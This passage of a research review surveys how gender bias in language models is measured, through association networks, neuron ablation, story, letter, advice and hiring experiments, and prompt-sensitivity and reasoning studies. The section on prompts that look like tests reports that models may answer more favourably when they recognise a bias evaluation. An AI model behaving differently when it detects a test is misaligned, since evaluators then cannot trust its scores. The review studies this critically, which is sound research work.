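Spreading activation preserves the total amount of activation, so the L1 norm is the same for both parties, and dividing by it leaves "joy" slightly closer to "democrat" (0.11) than to "republican" (0.10). The L2 norm is larger when activation is concentrated on a few words, as it is on "vote" for "democrat". Dividing by the L2 norm therefore lowers all the values for "democrat" relative to those for "republican", and "joy", like "anger", ends up closer to "republican" (0.17) than to "democrat" (0.14). An effect like this could push all eight emotions towards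 one party.

Abramski and colleagues disclose the problem and print both versions. They argue that opposite emotions towards the same party would be odd, and that researchers have to use theory to choose such settings. But a result selected because it fits a theory can't support the theory or the method. The rejected pattern also isn't so odd, because the network pools the answers of many people, some of whom may love a party that others hate. In the L1 version, the emotions in Mistral's network also all pointed to Republicans, although not all of these effects were significant, and Abramski and colleagues accepted that result.

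A better argument for L1 is that it preserves each word's share of the activation. This argument doesn't depend on liking the outcome, but it would also apply to the gender scores, which use L2. According to Abramski and colleagues, the results on gender stereotypes "converged towards the same patterns" with both norms, as did those on religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The finding that all four networks contain gender stereotypes therefore seems safe. The gap between a network's scores for female and male stereotypes is less certain, because a norm that favours the female starting words raises one score and lowers the other. Llama's scores of 0.153 and 0.722 would be worth checking with L1.

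### From a model's answers to its workings

A language model computes its answers by passing numbers through many layers. It doesn't look them up on a map of associations, which researchers draw afterwards. In 2023, Abramski and colleagues cautioned that although psychologists have tested the link between free association and theories of human memory, such a link is "mostly absent" for language models. They also said they couldn't tell from their networks why GPT-4 was more positive about mathematics.

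With openly available models, one can check how much the associations reveal about their internal representations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested this on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B. For each of 5,000 nouns, they asked for five free associations and repeated this 126 times. They counted two nouns as similar if a model gave similar associations for both. They then compared these similarities with those between the model's internal representations of the same nouns.

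The average correlation was only 0.18. General-purpose word vectors, which contain no information about the model being tested, did about as well (0.20), and the internal representations of the other models did far better (0.74). A forced-choice task, in which the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16, reached 0.43. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, since free answers are spread over such a huge vocabulary that two cues rarely share many of them.

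This doesn't directly test the gender networks, whose targets are mostly adjectives and which also use indirect links. Spreading activation may recover more information than comparing answers does. Still, 0.18 gives little reason to treat free associations as showing what a model represents internally.

A model's outputs can show the opposite of the association in its internal representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. When the gender of a florist, nurse or preschool teacher was unclear and the models had to choose, some or most of them answered "male", although their internal representations linked these jobs with women. No model answered "female" for a job that its internal representations linked with men. A concept network built from such answers would show the male default but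 miss the female association. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that also found social biases inside text models whose outputs were unbiased.

The most relevant study of model internals, Veloso and Schütze (2026), uses *GKnow*, a set of test prompts that separates factual gender from stereotype. Being female is part of the meaning of "mother", but a model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is relying on a stereotype. A concept network can contain both kinds of link, from "woman" to "mother" and from "woman" to "nurse". A reader can easily tell them apart, but this does not show that a developer could remove the second without affecting the first.

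Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for stating the gender of people like "the sister" and the circuit for people like "the nurse" had a Jaccard similarity of 0.84 for components and 0.42 for connections. The circuit for the stereotyped prompts fully reproduced the model's behaviour on factual prompts such as "She identifies as".

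They then switched off the 50 neurons (small computing units) that mattered most for the stereotyped prompts. The table shows the average probability of the expected answer before and after.

| Model | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 47.0% | 91.5% → 79.9% |
| Olmo 7B | 63.7% → 56.3% | 90.1% → 82.8% |

In Olmo, stereotyping and factual knowledge fell by about the same amount. One of Olmo's neurons has "she", "her" and "woman" at one end and "spokesman" and "handsome" at the other, and it contributes to answers on both stereotype and factual prompts. A test that covers only stereotypes would miss the loss of factual knowledge. On StereoSet, an older bias test, the same change reduced the probability of stereotyped answers from 65.6% to 61.4%, which looks like an improvement.

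The study shows that two links can be separate in a concept network yet depend on largely the same parts of the model. Both models tested are small, the prompts are in English, and switching off neurons is a crude method. The stereotypes concern jobs and personality, so the study doesn't show how these models store a link between men and physics.

### Checking scores and explaining behaviour

Concept networks are most useful for finding mistakes in scores. Anyone reading the words can spot errors or ambiguities such as Mistral's stray links to "input" and "output", the presence of "physic", a laxative, on a list of sciences, and GPT-3's "poison". Similar faults in a score based on word vectors could go unnoticed for years.

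Networks are also a good source of hypotheses, but testing a hypothesis on the network that suggested it would be circular. If "physics" leans male mainly because of "scientist", a model may show more bias when it describes physicists than when it explains physics, which a researcher can check with writing tasks. The words about sex that lie between "feminine" and "forceful" suggest a study of how people describe forceful women.

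Explaining why a model behaves as it does requires changing something inside the model. Schiekiera and colleagues propose altering specific activations and checking whether the model's associations shift as predicted. For gender and physics, one would also check whether its advice to students shifts. Outsiders can do this with Llama or Mistral but not with Haiku, so they can't confirm an explanation suggested by Haiku's network.

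## Experiments with stories, letters, study advice and hiring

Word tests and association networks record what a model links with men and women, but most people use chatbots to write something or make a decision. Task measures examine the resulting text and decisions directly. Researchers have applied them to bedtime stories, reference letters, university advice and hiring. Models often describe men and women in stereotyped terms, yet most newer models are slightly more likely to invite a woman to a job interview than a man with the same CV.

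### Stating the gender or leaving it open

In a matched-prompt experiment, researchers write two requests that differ only in a sign of gender, such as a name, a pronoun or the word "daughter". They repeat the comparison many times and check whether the model's answers differ more than chance would explain. The method comes from economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and varied whether the name sounded Black or White.

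For yes-or-no answers, the simplest metric is the gap between the two success rates. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the man gets a yes, $c$ the number in which only the woman does, and $N$ the number of all pairs, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, gave only the man a yes in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman a yes in 827. It gave both the same answer in the other 45,471 pairs. The yes rate was therefore 1.92 percentage points higher for men (923/48,048). If gender made no difference, the 2,577 pairs with different answers should divide about evenly, and chance would rarely move the men's count more than about 50 from the halfway point. The actual count was about 460 above it.

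In open generation, the prompt leaves the gender out and the researchers record which gender the model chooses. One metric is lift, which compares how common a trait $b$ is among characters with trait $a$ and among all characters:

$$\text{lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If women make up 45% of all the characters a model invents but 90% of its administrative assistants, the lift is 0.90/0.45 = 2.

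Open generation mainly concerns representational harm, because no real person is asking for something the model could give to one gender and not the other. Matched prompts can also be relevant to allocational harm when the output is something a person needs, such as advice or an interview.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues had 16 models write stories of 100 to 200 words for a girl or a boy. They chose this task partly because Lum and colleagues (2025) had found that standard bias benchmarks did not correlate with bias in longer texts such as bedtime stories. Each prompt specified a storyteller, the child's gender and the family's country of origin, which was one of 35. The researchers generated five stories for each combination and had 62,873 after removing failed attempts.

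The researchers then counted words from published lists of agency words, which relate to initiative and achievement, and communion words, which relate to warmth and care. The table gives matches per 1,000 words. The last column adjusts for differences in model, country and storyteller.

| Kind of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
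| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

A 150-word story for a son contains about 5.2 agency words, and one for a daughter about 4.8. A parent would have to read each child two or three stories before the son heard one more agency word than the daughter. The striking career figure is based on a list of only eight words, which appeared 320 times in the whole collection.

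The differences are small but consistent. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the ratio of agency to communion words was higher for sons, although the difference for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the study, had the largest difference, with a ratio about 49% higher for sons, compared with 16% across all models. The source of the difference varied by model. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons and about as many agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words and about as many communion words.

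It is less clear what the word counts measure in the stories. Three people read 50 matched pairs and judged which story in each pair had more agency, warmth and so on. Their judgements correlated at 0.67 with the counts of communion words, but only at 0.25 with the counts of agency words and 0.04 with those of ability words. The last two correlations are compatible with no relationship. A story in which a girl solves every problem can still contain few words from the agency list. None of the lists covers school subjects, so the study can't show whether boys hear more about astronomers than girls do.

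The prompts also differ somewhat from what parents write. The template uses "my [gender] child" where a parent would write "my daughter", and one of the storytellers is a family doctor. Real parents might mention that the child loves dinosaurs or ask for a different ending, and either could affect the story far more than the child's gender. The case for representational harm depends on a slight bias adding up over hundreds of evenings. Testing this would require studying children and comparing the stories with ordinary children's books, which may be more stereotyped.

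### The characters that models invent

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the largest open-generation study here. Most of the researchers work at the company Giskard AI. They fixed one trait of the main character, such as a job or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the model filled in the rest. With 79 traits, 36 situations, ten languages and 23 models, this produced about 650,000 stories. Three other models then labelled each story with the character's gender, age, religion, education and other traits.

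Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median answer was at least "agree". Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and around 200 harmless ones, such as old people being retired. The link from administrative support jobs to women appeared in all ten languages. In the other direction, 3 of the 23 models gave female characters administrative jobs at least twice as often as characters in general.

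The threshold makes some gender stereotypes hard to detect. A probability can't exceed 1, so the lift for "woman" can't exceed 1 divided by the share of women among all characters. If a model makes 60% of its characters women, the highest possible lift is 1.67, and the method would miss the stereotype even if every administrative assistant were a woman. Several studies have found that recent models write more women than men in many occupations, so the number of harmful associations is a poor basis for ranking models on gender.

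Le Jeune and colleagues also had the models rate how harmful the same associations were. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of the British participants, but the models judged gender associations more harshly than people did, and associations with age, religion and income more leniently. The researchers point out that gender has long been a focus of safety training. However, the human ratings come from one country, and people in India or Egypt might judge the associations in Hindi or Arabic stories differently.

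### Reference letters

In *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, write reference letters for men and women. The letters tended to praise women for warmth and men for leadership and ability. In part of the study, the prompt gave little more than a name, an age, a gender and an occupation, so the model had to invent the person's merits.

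People who ask for a real letter usually supply some facts about the candidate. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, where they gave five models full CVs and asked for a recommendation of up to three sentences, like the note a recruiter attaches when passing on an application. The notes for women had more adjectives describing warmth and fewer describing agency, matching the 2023 finding.

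Most of this difference came from the input. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues had described the women with words like "empathetic" and the men with words like "decisive", because people often write about candidates this way. The models partly repeated those words. When the researchers removed them from the notes, the difference shrank sharply. When both versions had the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect on these adjectives.

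The researchers deleted the same words from both notes in a pair. If they had deleted from each note only the words in its own CV, an unbiased model would have looked biased. "Strong", for example, appeared only in the male CVs, so it would have disappeared from the men's notes but not from the women's.

Other evidence on this kind of wording is mixed. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agency or communion words when models wrote CVs in German. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a neutrally instructed assistant wrote 400 career essays about men and 400 about women, and the small difference in agency wording was not significant. Neither study repeats the 2023 experiment, since CVs and career essays serve different purposes from letters of praise. Still, they suggest that the contrast between Kelly and Joseph doesn't appear in everything a model writes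 about people.

Letters written by people aren't a neutral baseline. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced all explicitly male words with female ones and trained models to guess the applicant's gender from the resulting text. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" helped predict that an applicant was a woman. The best accuracy was 68%, but always guessing "man" would have been slightly more accurate, because 69% of the letters were about men. Accuracy alone therefore isn't evidence that the letters reveal gender. The researchers also used a score that gives both genders equal weight, which is a better basis for their claim.

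A letter that describes a woman as warm but unassertive stereotypes her, and it becomes an allocational harm if she loses a place because of it. These experiments don't test whether that happens, because they end before anyone reads the letter. They also leave out the referee, who may rewrite a draft that doesn't fit the candidate.

### University recommendations

*Where Should I Study?* used prompts in which a final-year student states a gender, a nationality and a financial background, and asks for three universities with suitable master's programmes. It combined three genders (male, female and transgender), 40 nationalities and three economic classes into 360 profiles, and ran each prompt ten times on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. One version of the prompt added that the student had an excellent record in a particular subject.

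The models steered both transgender students and women towards social policy, and suggested engineering more often to men. This happened even when the prompt included a strong engineering background, but the result appears only in a chart without percentages, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

They do give numbers for academic alignment, which is the Jaccard similarity between the student's subjects and those of the suggested programmes. There are only five broad subject areas. For an engineering student, a programme that counts as both engineering and social science scores 1/2, and a purely engineering programme scores 1.

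| Student | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Female | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Men had the highest scores in all three models. This gap is more directly relevant to allocational harm than the skew in the stories.

The appendix gives results for prompts that stated only the student's gender. Llama most often suggested data science to women and computer science to men, and Mistral most often suggested computer science to both. Gender alone was therefore not enough to steer women away from technical subjects in these two models. It may affect the advice women get mainly in combination with nationality or class. The stereotype for transgender students was much more robust. With the same prompts, Llama and Gemma most often suggested gender studies to them, and Mistral most often suggested social work.

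The paper also seems carelessly prepared. It gives the number of answers as 21,600 in one place and 32,400 in another, and it supports a metric by citing a work by "Jane Doe and John Smith", which looks like a placeholder. Repeating the experiment independently with current models would be valuable, especially since the three models tested were small even in 2025.

The format probably exaggerates the role of gender, because a student who wants advice has little reason to mention their gender and social class but not what they enjoy. A student who gets an unsuitable suggestion can also reply that they want engineering, and a single-answer experiment doesn't show whether the model then corrects itself or keeps mixing in social policy. Nor does it show whether a less confident student would accept the first answer.

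### Hiring: more interviews, lower salaries

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, on 120 real anonymised CVs with different names or pronouns. The researchers asked in separate prompts how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Overall, women were 14.46% more likely than men to get the job, although the researchers, like many people, had expected the models to favour men. But most of the models offered women less money.

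Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues extended this work to Japan in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and asked five models to score them under 12 male and 12 female names.

| Study | Models | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7, from 2023–24 | Hiring decision | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired |
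| Gerszberg and colleagues | Same 7 | Pay | Women get under 3 cents less per dollar |
| Gao and colleagues | 13, from 2023–26 | Interview | GPT-3.5 favours men by 1.92 points; ten of twelve later models favour women by 0.18 to 5.80 points |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 5, including GPT-4o | Score from 1 to 10 | Women 0.162 points higher |
| Keita and colleagues | 5, including GPT-4o-mini | Salary estimate | Men 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

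Models have favoured women in selection across different CVs, languages and companies, but the preference isn't universal. Gao and colleagues found no gender gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.4 mini. Hoffstedde and colleagues write in their abstract that all five of their models favoured women, but the result for Llama 3.3 was not significant. Gerszberg and colleagues found that, when the prompt contained no added instructions, hiring differed significantly by gender in only three of seven models with pronouns and two of six with names.

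Most of these effects are small. A difference of 0.162 points would result if one woman in six scored a point higher than the equally qualified man. The figure from Gerszberg and colleagues of 89 cents for a woman per dollar for a man is their worst case, from one model in one industry with one prompt. Their bias score makes such comparisons harder because it uses 1 minus the p-value, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. For a completely unbiased model, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the score averages about 0.5 when it should be 0.

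The larger study by Keita and colleagues, which used 2,484 CVs, also found lower pay for women. The gap appeared in all five models, whether the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. This is only a partial replication, because both teams took their CVs from the same public collection and both tested GPT-3.5.

Keita and colleagues also checked how much of the gap was due to gender itself. For 300 CVs, they combined each name line (name, title and pronouns) with each style of description, so that some men were "empathetic" and some women "decisive". This splits the total gap exactly into the effect of the name line and the effect of the description. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The male name line raised the salary in three of four models for the ordinary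 recruiter, but in only one for the senior expert. Descriptions in the male style raised it in every case.

Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate by favoring women when a hiring question looks like a test for discrimination. Models may still give women lower salaries because a salary request looks less like such a test, and they can draw on text about real salaries, in which women earn less. None of these studies tested this explanation. They also asked about hiring and salary separately, so no model hired a simulated woman and then set her salary.

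The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women scores 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when the advertisement used agency words instead of communion words. Men's scores fell by 0.26, which was not significant. The same model can also give opposite results in different studies. GPT-3.5 favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but Hoffstedde and colleagues cite the JobFair study of 2024, in which the model was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The two studies used different CVs and tasks, and possibly different versions of the model.

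Hiring experiments come closest of these designs to measuring allocational harm, and a systematic preference for either gender is unequal treatment. But the outputs are simulated judgements. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the employer, job title, place and date of each vacancy. Keita and colleagues named no vacancy, and they note that their experiment had no budgets, competing applicants or interviews. A real recruiter may ignore the model's score, or use it only to reject the lower-scoring half of applicants, in which case a small bias affects only those near the cut-off.

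### Bias across the stages of training

Gao and colleagues think that the change from favouring men to favouring women comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Researchers can study this with OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI published the model at each stage along with the training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used the version with 7 billion parameters to follow gender bias through four stages:

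1. The base model has only learned to continue text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example requests and answers.
3. Preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and half came from prompts that let the model choose it, so the study combines matched prompts with open generation.

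When the choice of gender was left to the model, it wrote about women more often after training. The odds of a woman (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) were 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times at the end of training. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women in an occupation from 50% to 76%, but from 5% to only 14%, so a model can write about many more women and still keep its stereotypes. Relative to artists, the odds were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 0.006 times as high for carpenters.

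Most of the shift appeared after fine-tuning, and the estimates for the later stages are too uncertain to show a steady rise. Part of the shift may also come from the prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person text to complete, while they gave the later versions an ordinary request for a story. The base model already wrote a higher share of women than the American workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered, so the tendency began before fine-tuning.

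The fine-tuning data don't offer an obvious explanation. Female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Word counts may miss relevant patterns, for instance if the example stories have female heroes while the articles about engineers are about men.

Among the stories with a stated gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. After each later training stage, the men's stories were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than in the base model. The women's stories were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, and their increase was not significant at the two stages after that. Based on these figures, the women's stories ended up less varied than the men's, a difference in representation that counting female characters would not reveal.

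This result fits Gao and colleagues' idea that later training shifts models towards women. However, it comes from one small model, and choosing the gender of a fictional carpenter is a different task from judging a real applicant. The same training also made the stories about women relatively less varied, so its effect was not simply to make the model more favourable to women.

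## Whether scores survive a change of wording, setting or reasoning mode

Many bias scores come from a single prompt or a few similar ones. When Bai and colleagues reworded their gender-science test, four of their eight models gained or lost a clear link between boys and science. A score that changes this much with wording depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it is a poor guide to how the model answers other prompts.

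### Telling noise from a real difference

A model's answers should stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym, the answer options are reordered or the same prompt is run again. Other changes, such as setting the scenario in a different year, alter the question itself. A model that expects a nurse to be a woman more often in 1990 than in 2030 may be right about both years. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whether the right answer should change. If it shouldn't, any change in the answers is measurement error, and researchers need to know how much of it occurs even when the prompt stays the same.

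*BiAxisBias* compares how often answers change when a prompt is reworded with how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, had to agree or disagree with 200 stereotyped statements, 20 of them about gender alone. The paper used five wordings, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?". The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement. On a subset, the paper compared three different wordings with three identical prompts, and 10.5% of answers changed with the different wordings and 6.3% with the identical prompts. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore ordinary variation between runs. The remaining difference of 4.2 points is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero after accounting for the small number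 of models.

The wording still affected the share of stereotyped answers, which varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five questions, depending on the model. However, four of the five questions gave nearly the same ranking of models. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the same logic to languages, checking whether switching to another language lowers a model's bias score more than rewording the English does.

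Repeating one prompt many times doesn't remove the effect of its wording. If a researcher uses $k$ wordings and runs each $n$ times, the standard error of the average score is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Suppose these are 0.1 and 0.3. Fifty runs of one wording give an error of 0.11, and no number of extra runs can bring it below 0.10. Five runs of each of ten wordings cost the same and give an error of 0.05.

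*BiAxisBias* found a larger gain from using many templates with real data. Its full set of 401 prompt templates also varied the task, the tone, the role the model played and whose opinion the prompt described. The researchers compared smaller audits with the average over 360 of these templates that asked for a definite choice. With 200 answers per model, an audit that used one template missed this average by 10.6 points, while one that drew its answers at random from many templates missed by 1.9. The average is only a reference point, since nobody knows whether the templates resemble what people ask chatbots.

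Some gender measures are less sensitive to prompt changes. *Symphony of Bias* (2026) measured how models link musical instruments with gender and found negligible shifts across five wordings. In *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of gender and places, reordering the options affected the results more than any other prompt change, but every model still had a significant bias.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 gender questions from BBQ and found that the order of the options sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. It also compared multiple choice with agreement ratings and free text. In one item, a girl finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. Asked who is bad at math, Llama 3.1 8B picked the girl in multiple choice but answered "Neither of them" in free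 text. Models avoided a definite answer more often in free text, and Mistral 7B went from the most biased of the three in multiple choice to the least biased in free text.

### The same stereotype in another year

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed details that could reasonably matter. They took items from StereoSet, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option, and asked models which option most people would consider typical. An introduction specified a country, a year, a style (such as gossip or a direct statement) and an observer similar or dissimilar to the person addressed. Six models each answered 50 items in 360 such settings, or 18,000 prompts per model.

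The models chose the stereotype 2.6 to 9.1 percentage points more often when the setting was 1990 than when it was 2030. According to the abstract, this effect is significant in all the models tested, but in this experiment it was significant in only four of six. The effect did appear in all eight models in a second experiment, which used fewer settings but 4,229 items. The gossip setting raised the rate of stereotyped choices by 1 to 7 points in the first experiment but tended to lower it for Llama and Mistral in the second.

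The largest shift was 13 points, for DeepSeek v3.2 with a dissimilar observer. It needs confirmation, because it comes from 50 items and DeepSeek wasn't in the larger experiment. Grok 4.1 had a similar shift of 12 points on the 50 items, but its shift was −0.7 points on 1,847 items of the same type.

Basu and Chakraborty don't treat all sensitivity as a fault. If more people held traditional views in 1990, a model that picks the stereotype more often for that year is answering correctly. It's harder to see why gossip should change what most people consider typical. The researchers suggest collecting human answers to the same prompts, which would help separate the two cases. The published figures pool all of StereoSet's stereotypes, so they can't show whether scores for those about gender and science are equally sensitive.

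### Prompts that look like tests

Models may also answer differently when a prompt resembles a bias test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) described people by physical features such as a moustache or long hair and measured how likely six open models were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. One version was just "There is a person with long hair." Another told the model to complete this description "while inferring the described person's gender".

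They measured the shift between two versions as

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} \lvert P_1(g) - P_2(g) \rvert$$

where $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the shares of pronoun $g$ under each version. $D$ is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model switches completely. For most models it averaged about 0.5, so half of the probability moved to a different pronoun. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction. Across the models, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely.

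Mentioning gender also changes the question, so this isn't purely an effect of the prompt looking like a test. In the printed multiple-choice prompts, "they" also replaces "she" as an answer option when gender is mentioned, which could by itself explain some of the rise in "they".

A second experiment, by Gao and Kreiss, is closer to school subjects. They took an existing test that asks, for example, whether women or men prefer studying something, and put the words "Gender Bias Test:" before each prompt. Two parts of the test keep their numbers from older word-vector tests. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in those older tests, number 7 compares mathematics with the arts and number 8 compares science with the arts. Gao and Kreiss tested four sizes of Flan-T5, an old model family from Google. Positive scores indicate agreement with the stereotype.

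| Model | Mathematics and arts: original → labelled | Science and arts: original → labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 0.40 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 → −0.10 | 0.35 → −0.14 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.85 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.12 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.80 → 0.19 | 0.78 → 0.17 |

A three-word label removed most of the measured bias and slightly reversed it in one model, but the answers also became less varied in every case. For the largest model on mathematics, entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 0.96 to 0.35. The label may have made the models give the same gender for nearly every subject, which, as on the word test, lowers the score without making the answers fair.

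The experiment has no control label such as "Geography Test:", so the cause could be the word "test", the mention of gender bias or any unexpected opening. Gao and Kreiss see no need to assume that the models know they are being tested. Models may have learned that text about gender bias tends to use neutral language.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tried a more neutral note on newer models, telling them that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour. The note greatly reduced a bias unrelated to gender, and almost all the models mentioned more often that they were being tested. The researchers conclude that hidden awareness of being tested probably hadn't caused the original bias, because in that case the note would have changed nothing. The result suggests that gender tests may produce scores that are too favourable when models recognise the prompts as tests.

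### Switching reasoning on

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, studied how this affects Bai and colleagues' word test. They chose 15 of the original stereotypes and ran each 50 times per model, with and without reasoning. A score of 1 means a perfectly stereotyped answer.

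| Model | Average without → with reasoning | Gender and science without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.41 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 → 0.18 | 0.60 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.32 → 0.34 |

The Claude result best isolates the effect of reasoning, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two different models, which may differ in much more than reasoning. The reported GPT averages of 0.41 and 0.13 are also doubtful, because the 15 separate scores in the paper's appendix average 0.59 and 0.19, though the fall is about two thirds either way.

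Llama's result is weak evidence that reasoning has no effect. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning setting, so the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. But it also included an instruction not to include any additional text, and a model that followed that instruction could not write out its reasoning.

Averages also hide overcorrection, because a negative score lowers the average even when it reflects a strong bias in the opposite direction. With reasoning, Claude's score on body weight went from −0.13 to −0.72, so it strongly paired "fat" with pleasant words and "thin" with unpleasant ones. Ignoring the sign of each score, Claude's average fell from 0.61 to 0.32, which is still a clear improvement but smaller than the drop in the signed average. On skin tone, Claude remained almost perfectly stereotyped in both modes.

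As a control, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral by themselves, but "cause" often appears near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "peace". The models had to pair such verbs with pleasant or unpleasant words. Reasoning made no significant difference, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. But this single test used only eight verbs and could have missed a modest change.

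### Removal, suppression or recognition

Reasoning can only keep the association out of Claude's answers, not remove it from the model, because the stereotyped answers return when reasoning is off. Apsel and Jones suggest that the model may apply values from its training, either from the start or by correcting a stereotyped first draft. The control fits this idea, since nobody trains models to avoid pairing "cause" with "nightmares".

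*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* looked inside open models for signs of suppression. It tested five of them on questions from four bias tests, where the right answer was always that one can't tell. Step-by-step prompts raised Llama 3 8B's share of right answers on BBQ from 43% to 76%. But on a newer test about income and status, the prompts lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

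The researchers then trained small programs to predict a model's answer from its internal state. These programs usually worked well, whether or not the model was prompted to reason step by step. The researchers conclude that the bias remains inside the model. They may be right, but the programs may detect only the model's choice of answer, not a stored stereotype behind it.

Their evidence on the models' familiarity with the tests is more telling. Some of the models' reasoning repeated text from BBQ word for word, and the models made openly biased statements only on the one test published after their training data ended. The models may have learned how to answer well-known tests. But because there was only one newer test, its different subject matter could also explain the difference.

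Reasoning can also make an answer worse. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) examined 300 reasoning texts chosen to study failures and found that 85% repeated a stereotype that the question didn't support.

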